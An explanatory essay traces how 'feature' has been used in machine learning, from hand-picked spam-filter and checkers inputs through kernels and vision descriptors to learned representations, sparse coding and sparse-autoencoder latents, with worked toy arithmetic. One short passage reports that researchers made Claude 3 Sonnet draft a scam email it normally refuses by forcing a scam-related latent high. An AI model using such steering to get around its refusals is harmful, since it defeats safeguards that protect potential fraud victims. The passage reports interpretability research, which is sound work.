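# What a "feature" is in machine learning, from hand-engineered inputs to sparse-autoencoder latents

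## The word "feature" and the parts of a neural network it has been applied to

In machine learning, a feature is a unit of information that a model uses, or is said to use, to get from its input to its output. For most of the field's history, the word meant a measurement that a person chose and gave to a program, such as a patient's age or the number of black pixels in a scanned letter. Researchers later applied the word to parts of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers that training adjusts. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how these networks work internally, "feature" can now mean a single unit of a network, a pattern across many units, or a unit of another network that researchers train to analyse the original.

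These are different objects, and a sentence like "the model has a feature for spam" means something different for each. This ten-word email shows the difference: "Free prize inside! Reply today to claim your free gift."

### A filter that counts "free"

A spam filter of the 1990s needed numbers, so somebody had to decide what to count. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), a public dataset of 4,601 emails, has 57 columns of such counts and labels each one a "Feature". Forty-eight of them hold the percentage of an email's words that match a chosen word, one of which is "free". In the sample email, "free" makes up two words of ten, so the column holds 20. The dataset's documentation, by Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999), *SPAM E-mail Database*, gives an average of about 0.25 for this column and a maximum of exactly 20.

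Several such numbers in a fixed order make a vector, which for present purposes is just a list of numbers. The length of the list is its number of dimensions. Take three columns: the percentage of "free", the percentage of "george", and the longest run of capital letters. The email becomes (20, 0, 1). ("George" is a real Spambase column. The legitimate mail came from work and personal files, and one of the dataset's creators was George Forman.)

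The filter multiplies each number by a weight, a number that training sets, and adds up the results. This operation is the dot product of two vectors. With the invented weights (0.5, −3, 0.1) it gives

20 × 0.5 + 0 × (−3) + 1 × 0.1 = 10.1.

If the filter blocks everything that scores above 5, the email goes to the spam folder. A colleague's note, "George, are you free for lunch this Friday at noon?", is also ten words long. Its vector is (10, 10, 1) and its score is −24.9, so the filter lets it through.

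An input feature is a column in a table of data. It exists before any learning starts, and anyone can recompute it by hand. A count of the word "free", for example, ignores meaning, since "free prize" and "free lunch hour" both add to it. "Feature" is still used in this sense. Google's introductory machine-learning course labels the columns of a housing table "feature", and explanation tools for tabular data, such as SHAP, use the word for an input column.

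Hand-picked columns don't adapt when the data changes. *SMS Spam Filtering using Probabilistic Topic Modelling and Stacked Denoising Autoencoder* (2016) repeats a criticism from an earlier review of email filters that word counts, the most common features in that literature, stay fixed while spammers change their habits.

### A network with its own detectors

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits the text itself into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Suppose the vector for "free" is (3, 0) in both emails. This example uses two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short, but real models use hundreds to tens of thousands.

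The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. In the spam email, attention might add (0, 1) to the vector for "free" because "prize" is next to it, making the stream at that token (3, 1).

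The MLP consists of neurons. A neuron has one weight for each dimension of its input, plus a constant called a bias. It takes the dot product of weights and input, adds the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. (Other functions behave differently. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a sigmoid turns −2.0 into about 0.12, where ReLU would give 0.)

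One neuron has the weights (1, 2) and the bias −2. On the spam email it computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 2 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron then adds 3 × (0, 1) to the stream, which becomes (3, 4). In the lunch email, attention has added (1, −3) instead, so the stream is (4, −3). The neuron computes 4 − 6 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the stream does not change.

To classify an email, this small network takes the dot product of the final vector with (1, 1) and blocks anything above 5. The spam email scores 7 and the lunch email scores 1, so the network separates the two uses of "free", which the counting filter could not do from that column alone. In a trained network, this neuron's weights would come from training rather than from a designer.

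The feature could be the neuron, which has an activation of 3 for the offer and 0 for the lunch, or it could be a direction in the stream, such as the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product with this vector measures how far another vector points along its direction. It is 5 for the offer's vector, (3, 4), which lies entirely along that direction, and 0 for the lunch's vector, (4, −3), which has no component along it.

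The distinction between neurons and directions depends on the basis, the set of axes that gives a vector its coordinates. With new axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the spam vector has coordinates (5, 0) and the lunch vector has (0, 5). The vectors are the same, but their new coordinates are easier to read. According to Elhage and colleagues, the choice of axes should not matter in the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every weight table that touches it to match, and get the same model. The axes do matter among the neurons of an MLP, because ReLU acts on each neuron's number separately. A single neuron is therefore a natural candidate for a feature, while a single coordinate of the stream is not.

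Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 stream dimensions and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They provisionally attributed these outliers to the Adam optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, because it treats each coordinate separately. The outliers are a reason for caution about the theoretical claim that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, but they do not show that each coordinate stands for something.

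### A second network trained on the first

A useful direction is easy to find by eye with two dimensions and two emails, but not with thousands of dimensions. Researchers also suspect that networks hold more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for useful directions automatically. It is trained to rebuild another network's activation vectors using a large pool of units, called latents, with only a few active at a time.

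Each latent has two halves. An encoder decides how active the latent is, in the same way as a neuron: dot product, bias, ReLU. A decoder supplies a fixed direction, which the SAE multiplies by that activation. The rebuilt vector is the sum of these contributions plus a constant:

rebuilt vector = constant + (activation 1 × direction 1) + (activation 2 × direction 2) + …

An SAE for the two-dimensional stream could have three latents, with all constants set to zero. Each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding, and the three vectors are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). Their dot products with the spam vector (3, 4) are 5, 0 and −3, so only the first latent is active after ReLU. It contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the spam vector exactly. On the lunch vector, a different latent is the only active one, also with a value of 5.

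SAEs reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied SAEs to smaller models that classify text. In one that sorts news by topic, they show a latent that activates on sports statistics.

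Templeton and colleagues call the SAE's latents "features", and many later papers follow them. But a latent belongs to the SAE, and calling it a feature makes it hard to ask whether the original network uses anything that corresponds to it. Some recent work therefore uses separate terms. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use "latent" for the learned encoder-decoder pair and "feature" for a property of the model that the pair may capture. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction.

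### Removing a component and steering

Everything described so far comes from observing a network's activations. Researchers can also change the activations and run the rest of the network to see the effect, and two such interventions are common in the literature.

Ablating, or removing, a component means setting its contribution to zero. Ablating the toy neuron changes the spam email's vector from (3, 4) back to (3, 1). The score drops from 7 to 4, and the email gets through. Ablating the latent means subtracting its contribution, 5 × (0.6, 0.8), from the stream, which leaves (0, 0) and a score of 0. Both the neuron and the latent looked like "the offer feature", but removing the latent lowers the score by 7 rather than 3, because its direction also includes what the embedding and attention added to the stream before the neuron acted.

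Steering means moving the activations along a direction. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the lunch email's vector changes it to (7, 1), with a score of 8, so the network now blocks the invitation.

In its announcement of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, Anthropic described a full-scale counterpart, a latent that activates on scam emails. The model normally refuses to write such an email, but it drafted one when the researchers forced the latent to a high enough value.

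### Three questions for every period

The history of the word is easier to follow if we ask, for each use, who or what picks the feature, where it is, and what test shows that something is a feature.

People and machines usually both play a part in choosing features. For *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) wrote about 35 phrases such as "FREE!" by hand and added some 20 other properties, most of them from a short brainstorming meeting. They also included every word in the mail as a candidate, then used a statistical measure to select the 500 candidates most informative about whether a message was junk. Much more recently, Anthropic researchers studying Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with a list of 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about each, and extracted a characteristic pattern of activations for every word. They chose the concepts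 themselves but took the directions from the network's activations. With an SAE, people set the number of directions, and training determines what those directions are.

Where a feature is located depends on which meaning of the word is intended. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The distinction hardly matters for the counting filter, because the column records the property directly. In the toy network, the content is the property "this is an offer", and the neuron and the direction are competing candidates for the vehicle. An SAE latent's decoder direction lies in the original network's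 activation space, but the encoder that determines when the latent is active belongs to the SAE.

Designers of input features could test a feature by adding it and checking whether the program did better on new data. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on 251 later messages. With words alone, 97.1% of the messages it flagged were junk, and it caught 94.3% of the junk. Adding the phrases barely helped. Adding the remaining hand-made features, such as the type of the sender's internet domain, raised the figures to 100% and 98.3%. The test set was small, but this is a sound way to show that a feature is useful to the filter, which was the only claim being made.

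A claim about what a network itself uses needs more evidence. Templeton and colleagues try to establish both that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that changing the latent's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The toy network shows why the first is not enough. The direction (1, −1) separates the two emails perfectly, with dot products of −1 and 7. But the score depends only on the sum of the coordinates, so adding any multiple of this direction to either vector leaves the score unchanged, and the network makes no use of the information that separates the emails. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that being able to read refusal off a layer's activations does not show that the layer computes refusal.

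Steering can also mislead. Adding (5, 0) to the lunch vector raises the score from 1 to 6, which is enough to block the email. But the first coordinate doesn't detect offers, since it was 3 for the offer and 4 for the lunch.

The direction (0.6, 0.8) passes both tests, but so does (1, 1), which gives 7 for the offer and 1 for the lunch and also steers the verdict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real models: a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal is not necessarily the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal.

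## Features chosen by designers, 1950s to 2012

In this section, "feature" means an input feature. In the first learning programs, a designer wrote the features and the program learned how much weight to give each one. This approach lasted about half a century and produced a respectable checkers player in the 1950s and a fast face detector in 2001.

### Checkers terms and demons

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. The score is a weighted sum of terms that Samuel defined himself. One term, GAP, counts the single empty squares that separate two of a player's pieces along a diagonal, or a piece from the edge of the board.

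Samuel wrote 38 terms, plus one for the balance of pieces. Sixteen counted towards the score at any time, and the other 22 were in reserve. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for a position with a new score based on further play and look-ahead. It raised the weights of terms whose sign tended to match the sign of the difference. The active term with the weakest such correlation got a mark against it. After eight marks, a term moved to the bottom of the reserve list and the term at the top replaced it.

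After eight to ten hours of machine time, Samuel's checkers program played better than he did. But it selected features only from his list, much as the 1998 junk-mail filter selected from its designers' candidates.

Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) proposed a similar design for recognising patterns such as letters. Small units called demons work in parallel on several levels. The lowest level holds the image, and the demons above it compute simple functions of it. Each "cognitive demon" computes a weighted sum of their outputs as evidence for one letter and "shrieks" in proportion to the total. A decision demon picks the loudest. Learning adjusts the weights, but the designer collects the functions and guesses the initial weights.

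Textbooks often call the function-computing units "feature demons", as Oxford University Press's *Sensation & Perception* does. Selfridge's own figure labels them "computational demons".

### Machines that write their own terms

Samuel anticipated the complaint that his program should generate its own terms, and replied that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". He was not very happy with his own list. Checkers experts seemed to use some concepts that he could not define precisely enough to program. Some terms on his list had nothing to do with the usual lore of the game, and he had found them more or less by accident. One was the second moment of the pieces about a diagonal of the board, which measures how widely they spread around that line. He included many overlapping terms and hoped that together they covered whatever mattered.

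Two years later, Minsky's survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), treated the same problem at length. Minsky called a feature a "property" and defined it as a function that returns yes or no for any figure. He described a scheme of Selfridge's for generating new properties from a few elementary operations on pictures. One operation keeps only the edges of solid shapes, another keeps only the corners, and a third counts the points that remain. Applied in that order to a filled triangle, they give 3.

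The machine would try random chains of such operations on labelled letters, discard the chains that did not help tell the letters apart, and build new ones from steps that had often followed one another in the good chains. Minsky thought this line of work incomplete but of the greatest importance. The designer would no longer choose the properties directly, but the machine could find only those that combined operations somebody had supplied.

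The rival approach was to wire detectors at random, as Frank Rosenblatt did in the perceptron, an early neural network. Minsky thought this was extremely unlikely to produce enough useful properties if the pattern was at all abstract, and he doubted that such networks could ever recognise the class of figures with two separate parts. They could reweight the properties they had but couldn't get better ones. This is a good argument against leaving randomly wired detectors unchanged, but it doesn't apply to networks that train their detectors, which later took over much of the designer's work.

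### The ugly duckling theorem

If designers don't know which properties matter and so use all of them with equal weight, every object resembles every other object to exactly the same degree. Satosi Watanabe proved this and in 1969 called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes a duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

In an example with three birds, duckling A is yellow and asleep, duckling B is yellow and awake, and the cygnet is grey and awake. If two predicates count as the same when they are true of the same birds, each predicate is defined by three yes-or-no choices, one for each bird, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

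| Predicate | Duckling A | Duckling B | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| is yellow | yes | yes | no |
| is grey or asleep | yes | no | yes |
| is awake | no | yes | yes |
| is asleep | yes | no | no |
| is yellow and awake | no | yes | no |
| is grey | no | no | yes |
| is a fish | no | no | no |

Each pair of birds shares two predicates. The two ducklings share "is a bird" and "is yellow", duckling A and the cygnet share "is a bird" and "is grey or asleep", and duckling B and the cygnet share "is a bird" and "is awake". By this count, the cygnet is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other.

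In general, n objects have 2ⁿ predicates, because each predicate is either true or false of each object. A predicate that is true of both x and y can be true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such predicates, whichever two objects x and y are. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of x and false of y.

Minsky's illustration provides a larger example, using three properties of a drawing: whether it consists of straight lines, whether it is connected and whether it contains a loop. These distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of drawing, and combining them with "and", "or" and "not" gives 2⁸ = 256 predicates. Any two of the eight kinds share 2⁶ = 64 of these. A square therefore shares as many predicates with a circle, which differs from it in one property, as with a drawing that differs in all three.

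Whether a predicate such as "is grey or asleep" seems contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Suppose a language has a basic word "drab" that is true of duckling A and the cygnet. In that language "yellow" is the compound predicate, since the yellow birds are the ones that are asleep or not drab. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, put his duckling alongside the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. Both are examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

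The solution is to give some predicates more weight than others. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson) considers other solutions, such as denying that every predicate picks out a real property, and ends by weighting shared properties by how natural or important they are. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) weights a predicate by the length of the computer programs that generate it, so that simple predicates dominate and some pairs of objects come out more similar than others. This is less arbitrary than weighting by taste, but program length depends on the programming language, and a language with "drab" built in would give different weights to small predicates like these.

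The theorem implies that a machine-learning program can't group things by similarity until something has favoured some features over others. It doesn't specify whether that something is a person, a training process or evolution, but in Samuel's time it was mostly a person.

### Weighted sums and kernels

Samuel's scoring rule, Selfridge's cognitive demons and the spam filter that counts "free" share one mathematical form:

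score(x) = w·φ(x).

Here x is the raw object, such as a board or an email. The designer writes the function φ, which turns x into a vector of features, and training sets the weights w.

A weighted sum can add credit for freedom of movement and for control of the centre, but it can't make the value of one depend on the other. Features that stand for combinations of terms can. Samuel split the range of each simple term in two and formed four "and" terms for every pair: both high, both low, and the two mixed cases. His 27 simple terms make 351 pairs, so a full set would have had 1,404 combinations. That was far more than he could use, and he included eleven of them.

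After 42 games, six of the twelve leading terms in Samuel's checkers program were combinations. The top one joined freedom of movement with control of the centre, both of which the program had by then discarded as separate terms. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, his follow-up paper, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which list a value for each combination of terms and which he considered much better.

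Kernels made it possible to use enormous numbers of combinations without listing them. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, applied the idea in what became the support vector machine, a method for drawing a boundary between two classes. The weight vector that this method finds is itself a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors: w = α₁φ(x₁) + α₂φ(x₂) + … Substituting this into the linear model gives

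score(x) = α₁ φ(x₁)·φ(x) + α₂ φ(x₂)·φ(x) + …

(The full method also adds a constant.) The function φ now appears only inside dot products. If a function K(x, z), called the kernel, equals φ(x)·φ(z) and is quick to compute, the program can use K without ever computing φ.

A small example shows that such functions exist. Let φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two coordinates of x. The middle feature is a combination term because it multiplies the two inputs. With x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the feature vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The shortcut gives the same result by squaring the dot product of the original inputs, (1 × 3 + 2 × 1)² = 5² = 25.

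A kernel saves little computation with two inputs, but a 16 × 16 image has 256 pixels, which give about 183 million different products of four pixels (repeats allowed). A kernel accounts for all of these products by taking the dot product of two images' 256 pixel values and raising it to the fourth power. The popular Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, corresponds to a φ with infinitely many features.

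A designer who uses a kernel is still, in effect, choosing features. A kernel is a measure of similarity, and by Watanabe's argument any useful measure of similarity favours some features over others. The designer who picks a kernel has therefore picked φ too, without having to write it out. But the features no longer come as a list with names. One can look up what GAP counts, but nobody will read through 183 million products of pixels. Some machine-learning systems thus had features without individual names well before anyone looked for features inside a large neural network.

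### Numbers for images

Researchers took hand-designed features furthest in computer vision. Raw pixels make poor features for a weighted sum because moving an object slightly to the left changes most of them. Minsky had already asked for properties that stay the same when a figure changes size or position. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s built this stability into their methods, one type of variation at a time.

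The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) describes small patches of an image so that a program can find the same patch in another photograph. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) explains the method. The program first looks for points that stand out from their surroundings at some scale. It then takes a 16 × 16 grid of samples around each point, sized to that scale and turned to match the main direction of the local edges, to compensate for zoom and rotation. At each sample it measures the gradient, which is the direction in which the image brightens fastest and how steeply it brightens.

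The program then divides the grid into 16 squares and, for each square, adds up the gradient strength in each of eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. Because each sum covers a whole square, small shifts in the image have little effect on it. Scaling the 128 numbers to a vector of length 1 cancels changes in contrast. The program then caps every number at 0.2 and rescales the vector, so that a few strong edges under odd lighting can't dominate the result. Lowe chose 0.2 by testing values on photographs of the same objects in different light.

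In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) used similar components to detect pedestrians. Their method, HOG, divides a window of 64 × 128 pixels into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and records gradient strength in nine directions for each cell. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 and rescales the 4 × 9 = 36 numbers in each block together. The window is 8 cells wide and 16 high, so a block that moves one cell at a time has 7 positions across and 15 down, which gives 7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers in total. A linear support vector machine learns one weight for each number, so the detector again has the form w·φ(x).

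Much of the paper compares alternatives, and small decisions affected the results. Blurring the image before taking gradients was a common precaution against noise, but heavy blurring reduced the share of pedestrians detected from 89% to 80%, at a fixed rate of one false alarm per 10,000 windows. The best φ also depended on the object being detected. Ignoring whether an edge runs from dark to light or from light to dark helped with people, presumably because clothes and backgrounds come in all shades, but keeping that information helped with cars and motorbikes.

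The face detector in Viola and Jones's *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) left more of the choice to the learning algorithm. Each feature is a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. The designers specified a few layouts of rectangles, and the pool of candidate features contained every size and position of those layouts that fits in a 24 × 24 pixel window. The pool has over 180,000 features according to the 2001 paper and 160,000 according to the 2004 journal version, both far more than the window's 576 pixels.

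A procedure called AdaBoost picks features from this pool one at a time, each time choosing the one that best separates faces from other images using a simple threshold. It then gives more weight to the examples that feature got wrong, so that the next choice helps correct those errors. The finished detector uses about 6,000 features in 38 stages. The early stages use few features and reject most image windows immediately, so in testing the detector computed an average of only ten features per window. It could process 15 small video frames a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

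The first feature that AdaBoost selected compares the brightness of the eye region with that of the upper cheeks, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. Eyes are usually darker than both. Viola and Jones hadn't programmed this in. They defined a family of rectangles, and recognised what the first two selected features were useful for by laying them over a face. Interpreting features after training later became a research field for neural networks, but here it only required looking at two pictures. Viola and Jones give no such interpretation for most of the other 6,000 features.

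### What the features decided

In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos (2012) summed up practitioners' experience of these decades, calling features "easily the most important factor" in whether a project succeeds. Learning is easy when many independent features each correlate well with the answer, but it may be impossible when the answer is a very complicated function of the available features. Most of the effort in a project typically goes into features because they depend on the domain, while learning algorithms are largely general-purpose.

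This is one expert's judgement, but HOG is a fair example, since the nine-point drop from blurring came from changing φ while the learning method stayed the same. Domingos also warns against testing candidate features one by one, because a feature that looks irrelevant alone may matter in combination. This happened in Samuel's program, which dropped control of the centre as a separate term but ended up relying on a combination that included it.

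Designers in this period knew what each feature meant before the program ran, an advantage that later researchers lost. Nobody had to experiment on Samuel's checkers program to learn what its GAP feature measured. Kernels are the main exception, but there are smaller ones. Samuel could say exactly how to compute the second moment about a diagonal, for example, but not why it should help a player win. Still, people could settle a dispute about what a feature measured by reading its definition.

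A program with hand-chosen features could take account only of what somebody had thought to define. Leaving something out does the most damage when the features describe a goal. Samuel let his program adjust every weight except the one on the balance of pieces, because that term defined the program's goal. He noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and learn to play it better and better.

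### Rewards made of chosen features

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a goal from behaviour. A program watches an expert and infers a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable it is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is linear in features that the designer has picked:

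R(s) = w·φ(s),

where s is the current situation. For driving, φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in. The weights w say how much the expert cares about each, and they are unknown.

The method gets around this by comparing averages. For any way of behaving, or policy, let μ be the expected total of the feature vectors along the way, with later moments counting for less:

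μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected total reward is w·μ. If w has length at most 1, the learner's and expert's expected rewards therefore differ by no more than the distance between their μ vectors. A learner whose μ is close to the expert's can do about as well as the expert without knowing w.

Abbeel and Ng tested this in a simulated highway with features for the lane, the shoulders and nearby cars. The program learned to imitate each of several driving styles, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, from two minutes of demonstration per style.

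The guarantee depends on φ containing everything the expert cares about. Suppose an expert driver spends a tenth of the time in the right lane and goes there only to let ambulances pass. The designer's φ records lanes and collisions but not ambulances. A learner that moves to the right lane at random for a tenth of the time has the same average for the lane feature. If neither driver collides with anything, their μ vectors match, and every w gives them equal reward. Longer demonstrations wouldn't help, because the two drivers differ only in something that φ leaves out. To tell them apart, the designer would have to think of ambulances and add a feature for them or, as researchers later proposed, take the features from inside a trained network.

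## Features learned from data, 1986 to 2019

In this section, "feature" means a property that a network learns to detect and that nobody specified. Samuel had written in 1959 that no satisfactory scheme existed for a program to generate its own terms. Back-propagation, a training procedure that became widely known in 1986, was such a scheme. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote that the ability to create useful new features set back-propagation apart from earlier methods such as the perceptron, in which people set the feature detectors by hand.

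### Back-propagation

Back-propagation trains networks with hidden units, which sit between input and output and whose correct values the task doesn't specify. The weights start as small random numbers. The network processes an example, and the error E is half the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and the desired ones. The procedure then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight w changes by

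Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w,

where ε is a small step size, and the cycle repeats. A hidden unit's incoming weights determine what it detects, so changing them changes the feature itself. Samuel's program could change only how much a finished feature counted.

In one of Rumelhart and colleagues' examples, a network was trained to detect whether a row of six on/off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, because a single input taken alone is no evidence either way. A network with two hidden units solved the problem after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The weights into one hidden unit were roughly in the proportions 4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4. In a symmetrical row, every input cancels its mirror image and the total is 0. In any other row the total is not 0, because each setting of three inputs gives a different sum with the weights 4, −1 and 2. The second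 hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so one of the two becomes active for every asymmetrical row and switches the output off.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, applied the procedure to two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each has twelve people over three generations, and the two trees have the same shape, so Colin in the English tree corresponds to Alfonso in the Italian one. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) give 104 facts, for example that Colin's aunts are Jennifer and Margaret. The network receives a person and a relation and must output the people who complete the fact.

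The input has 24 units for people and 12 for relations, with one unit active in each group. This code is deliberately uninformative. All pairs of people are equally similar, as all birds were in Watanabe's theorem, so Colin's unit is no more like his sister's than like an Italian grandmother's. The 24 person units feed into six hidden units, and the 12 relation units into another six, so the later layers receive only six numbers about the person. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units, lead to an output layer with one unit for each of the 24 people.

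Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes. After every update he also shrank every weight by 0.2%, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. That made the weights easier to read, and he could look up which people pushed each of the six units up or down:

- Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar codes.
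- Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

The training facts don't include anyone's generation or branch of the family, but representing these makes it easier to predict relationships such as who is whose aunt, which is all the network was trained to do.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which a designer would probably have listed first. Hinton's explanation is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six relation units encoded the sex of the answer. If the relations had included "spouse", predicting the second person's sex would have required knowing the first's. The features a network learns therefore depend on the task as well as on the things they describe, and a network may not encode a real property that is obvious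 to people if training doesn't require it.

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting points, and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are very few, but a program that relied on direct correlations would have tended to get them wrong, because in the training facts the person in each question had appeared with other people but never with the correct answer.

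Hinton called unit 2's function "generation," but to avoid awkward questions about whether a network really understands what "old" means, he suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active. A unit then divides the 24 people into two groups. There are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, ways to do that, and learning is a search for a few that help express the regularities in the facts. The training error supplied the preference that Watanabe's theorem requires.

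### Microfeatures and distributed representations

Hinton's network represents Colin by a pattern over six units, each of which also helps represent everyone else. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast this with a local representation, which gives each thing its own unit. They use the term "microfeature" for the property that an active unit represents. Six on/off units can represent only six people locally, but their 2⁶ = 64 patterns are more than enough to represent 24 people.

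Sharing units also makes a network generalise. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of every unit in the chimpanzee pattern, and since the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training reverses the change to the weights from units that all apes share, but keeps it on the weights from units that distinguish chimpanzees. A network with local units would need a separate mechanism to generalise in this way.

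A less obvious result concerns units that respond to a broad range of things. Suppose each unit is active whenever a dot falls inside its own circular zone of a plane, and the zones overlap. Larger zones sound sloppier, but they locate the dot more precisely, because a moving dot crosses more boundaries and each crossing changes the pattern of active units. With n units and zones of radius r, in a space of k dimensions, the precision is proportional to

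n × rᵏ⁻¹.

For something with six dimensions, such as an edge in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius of each zone makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding and pointed out that if many dots are present at once, each zone contains several of them, and the active units no longer show where the dots are. Coarse coding therefore works only when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. The same condition appears much later in the theory of superposition.

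Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that distributed patterns are harder to name than single units, but added that labelling one unit per concept can give an illusion of understanding if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting units. After 2013, researchers took up the separate question of whether single units should be named at all.

### Sparse coding

The family-tree network needed somebody to supply the right answers. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used only photographs. They assumed that any small patch of an image is a weighted sum of elements from a fixed set:

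patch ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The elements d₁, d₂ and so on are small images that all patches share, while the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on differ from patch to patch. Both come from minimising

E = Σ (patch − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first term sums the squared reconstruction error over all pixels. The second penalizes the coefficients, with weight λ. The original formula also divides each coefficient by a constant. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S, including |a| and log(1 + a²), with similar results.

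The penalty favours codes that use few elements. The spam email in the first section had the vector (3, 4). If the elements are the original axes, its coefficients are 3 and 4, and the penalty is 7, taking S as the absolute value. If one element points along (0.6, 0.8), a single coefficient of 5 gives the same vector, and the penalty is 5. Both codes rebuild the vector perfectly, so the second is better because its penalty is lower.

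Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the elements fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E. It then adjusts the elements slightly to reduce the average E over many patches. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random elements and showed the algorithm about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. Nearly all the elements became small edge detectors, each with its own position, orientation and scale.

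This happened because an edge determines the brightness of a whole line of pixels at once, and a patch of a photograph rarely contains many edges. An element shaped like an edge can therefore account for many pixels with one coefficient, whereas broad waves would need several. Principal components analysis, an older method that looks for the directions in which data vary most, doesn't find edges because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. It gives much the same components for noise that has the same pairwise correlations as photographs but no edges.

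Olshausen and Field checked whether the algorithm produces edges regardless of its input. They ran it on artificial images built from single pixels, gratings or short striped patches, and in each case it recovered the components they had used. So the edges came from the photographs. The preference for few components came from the researchers, who had conjectured in advance that natural images have this structure.

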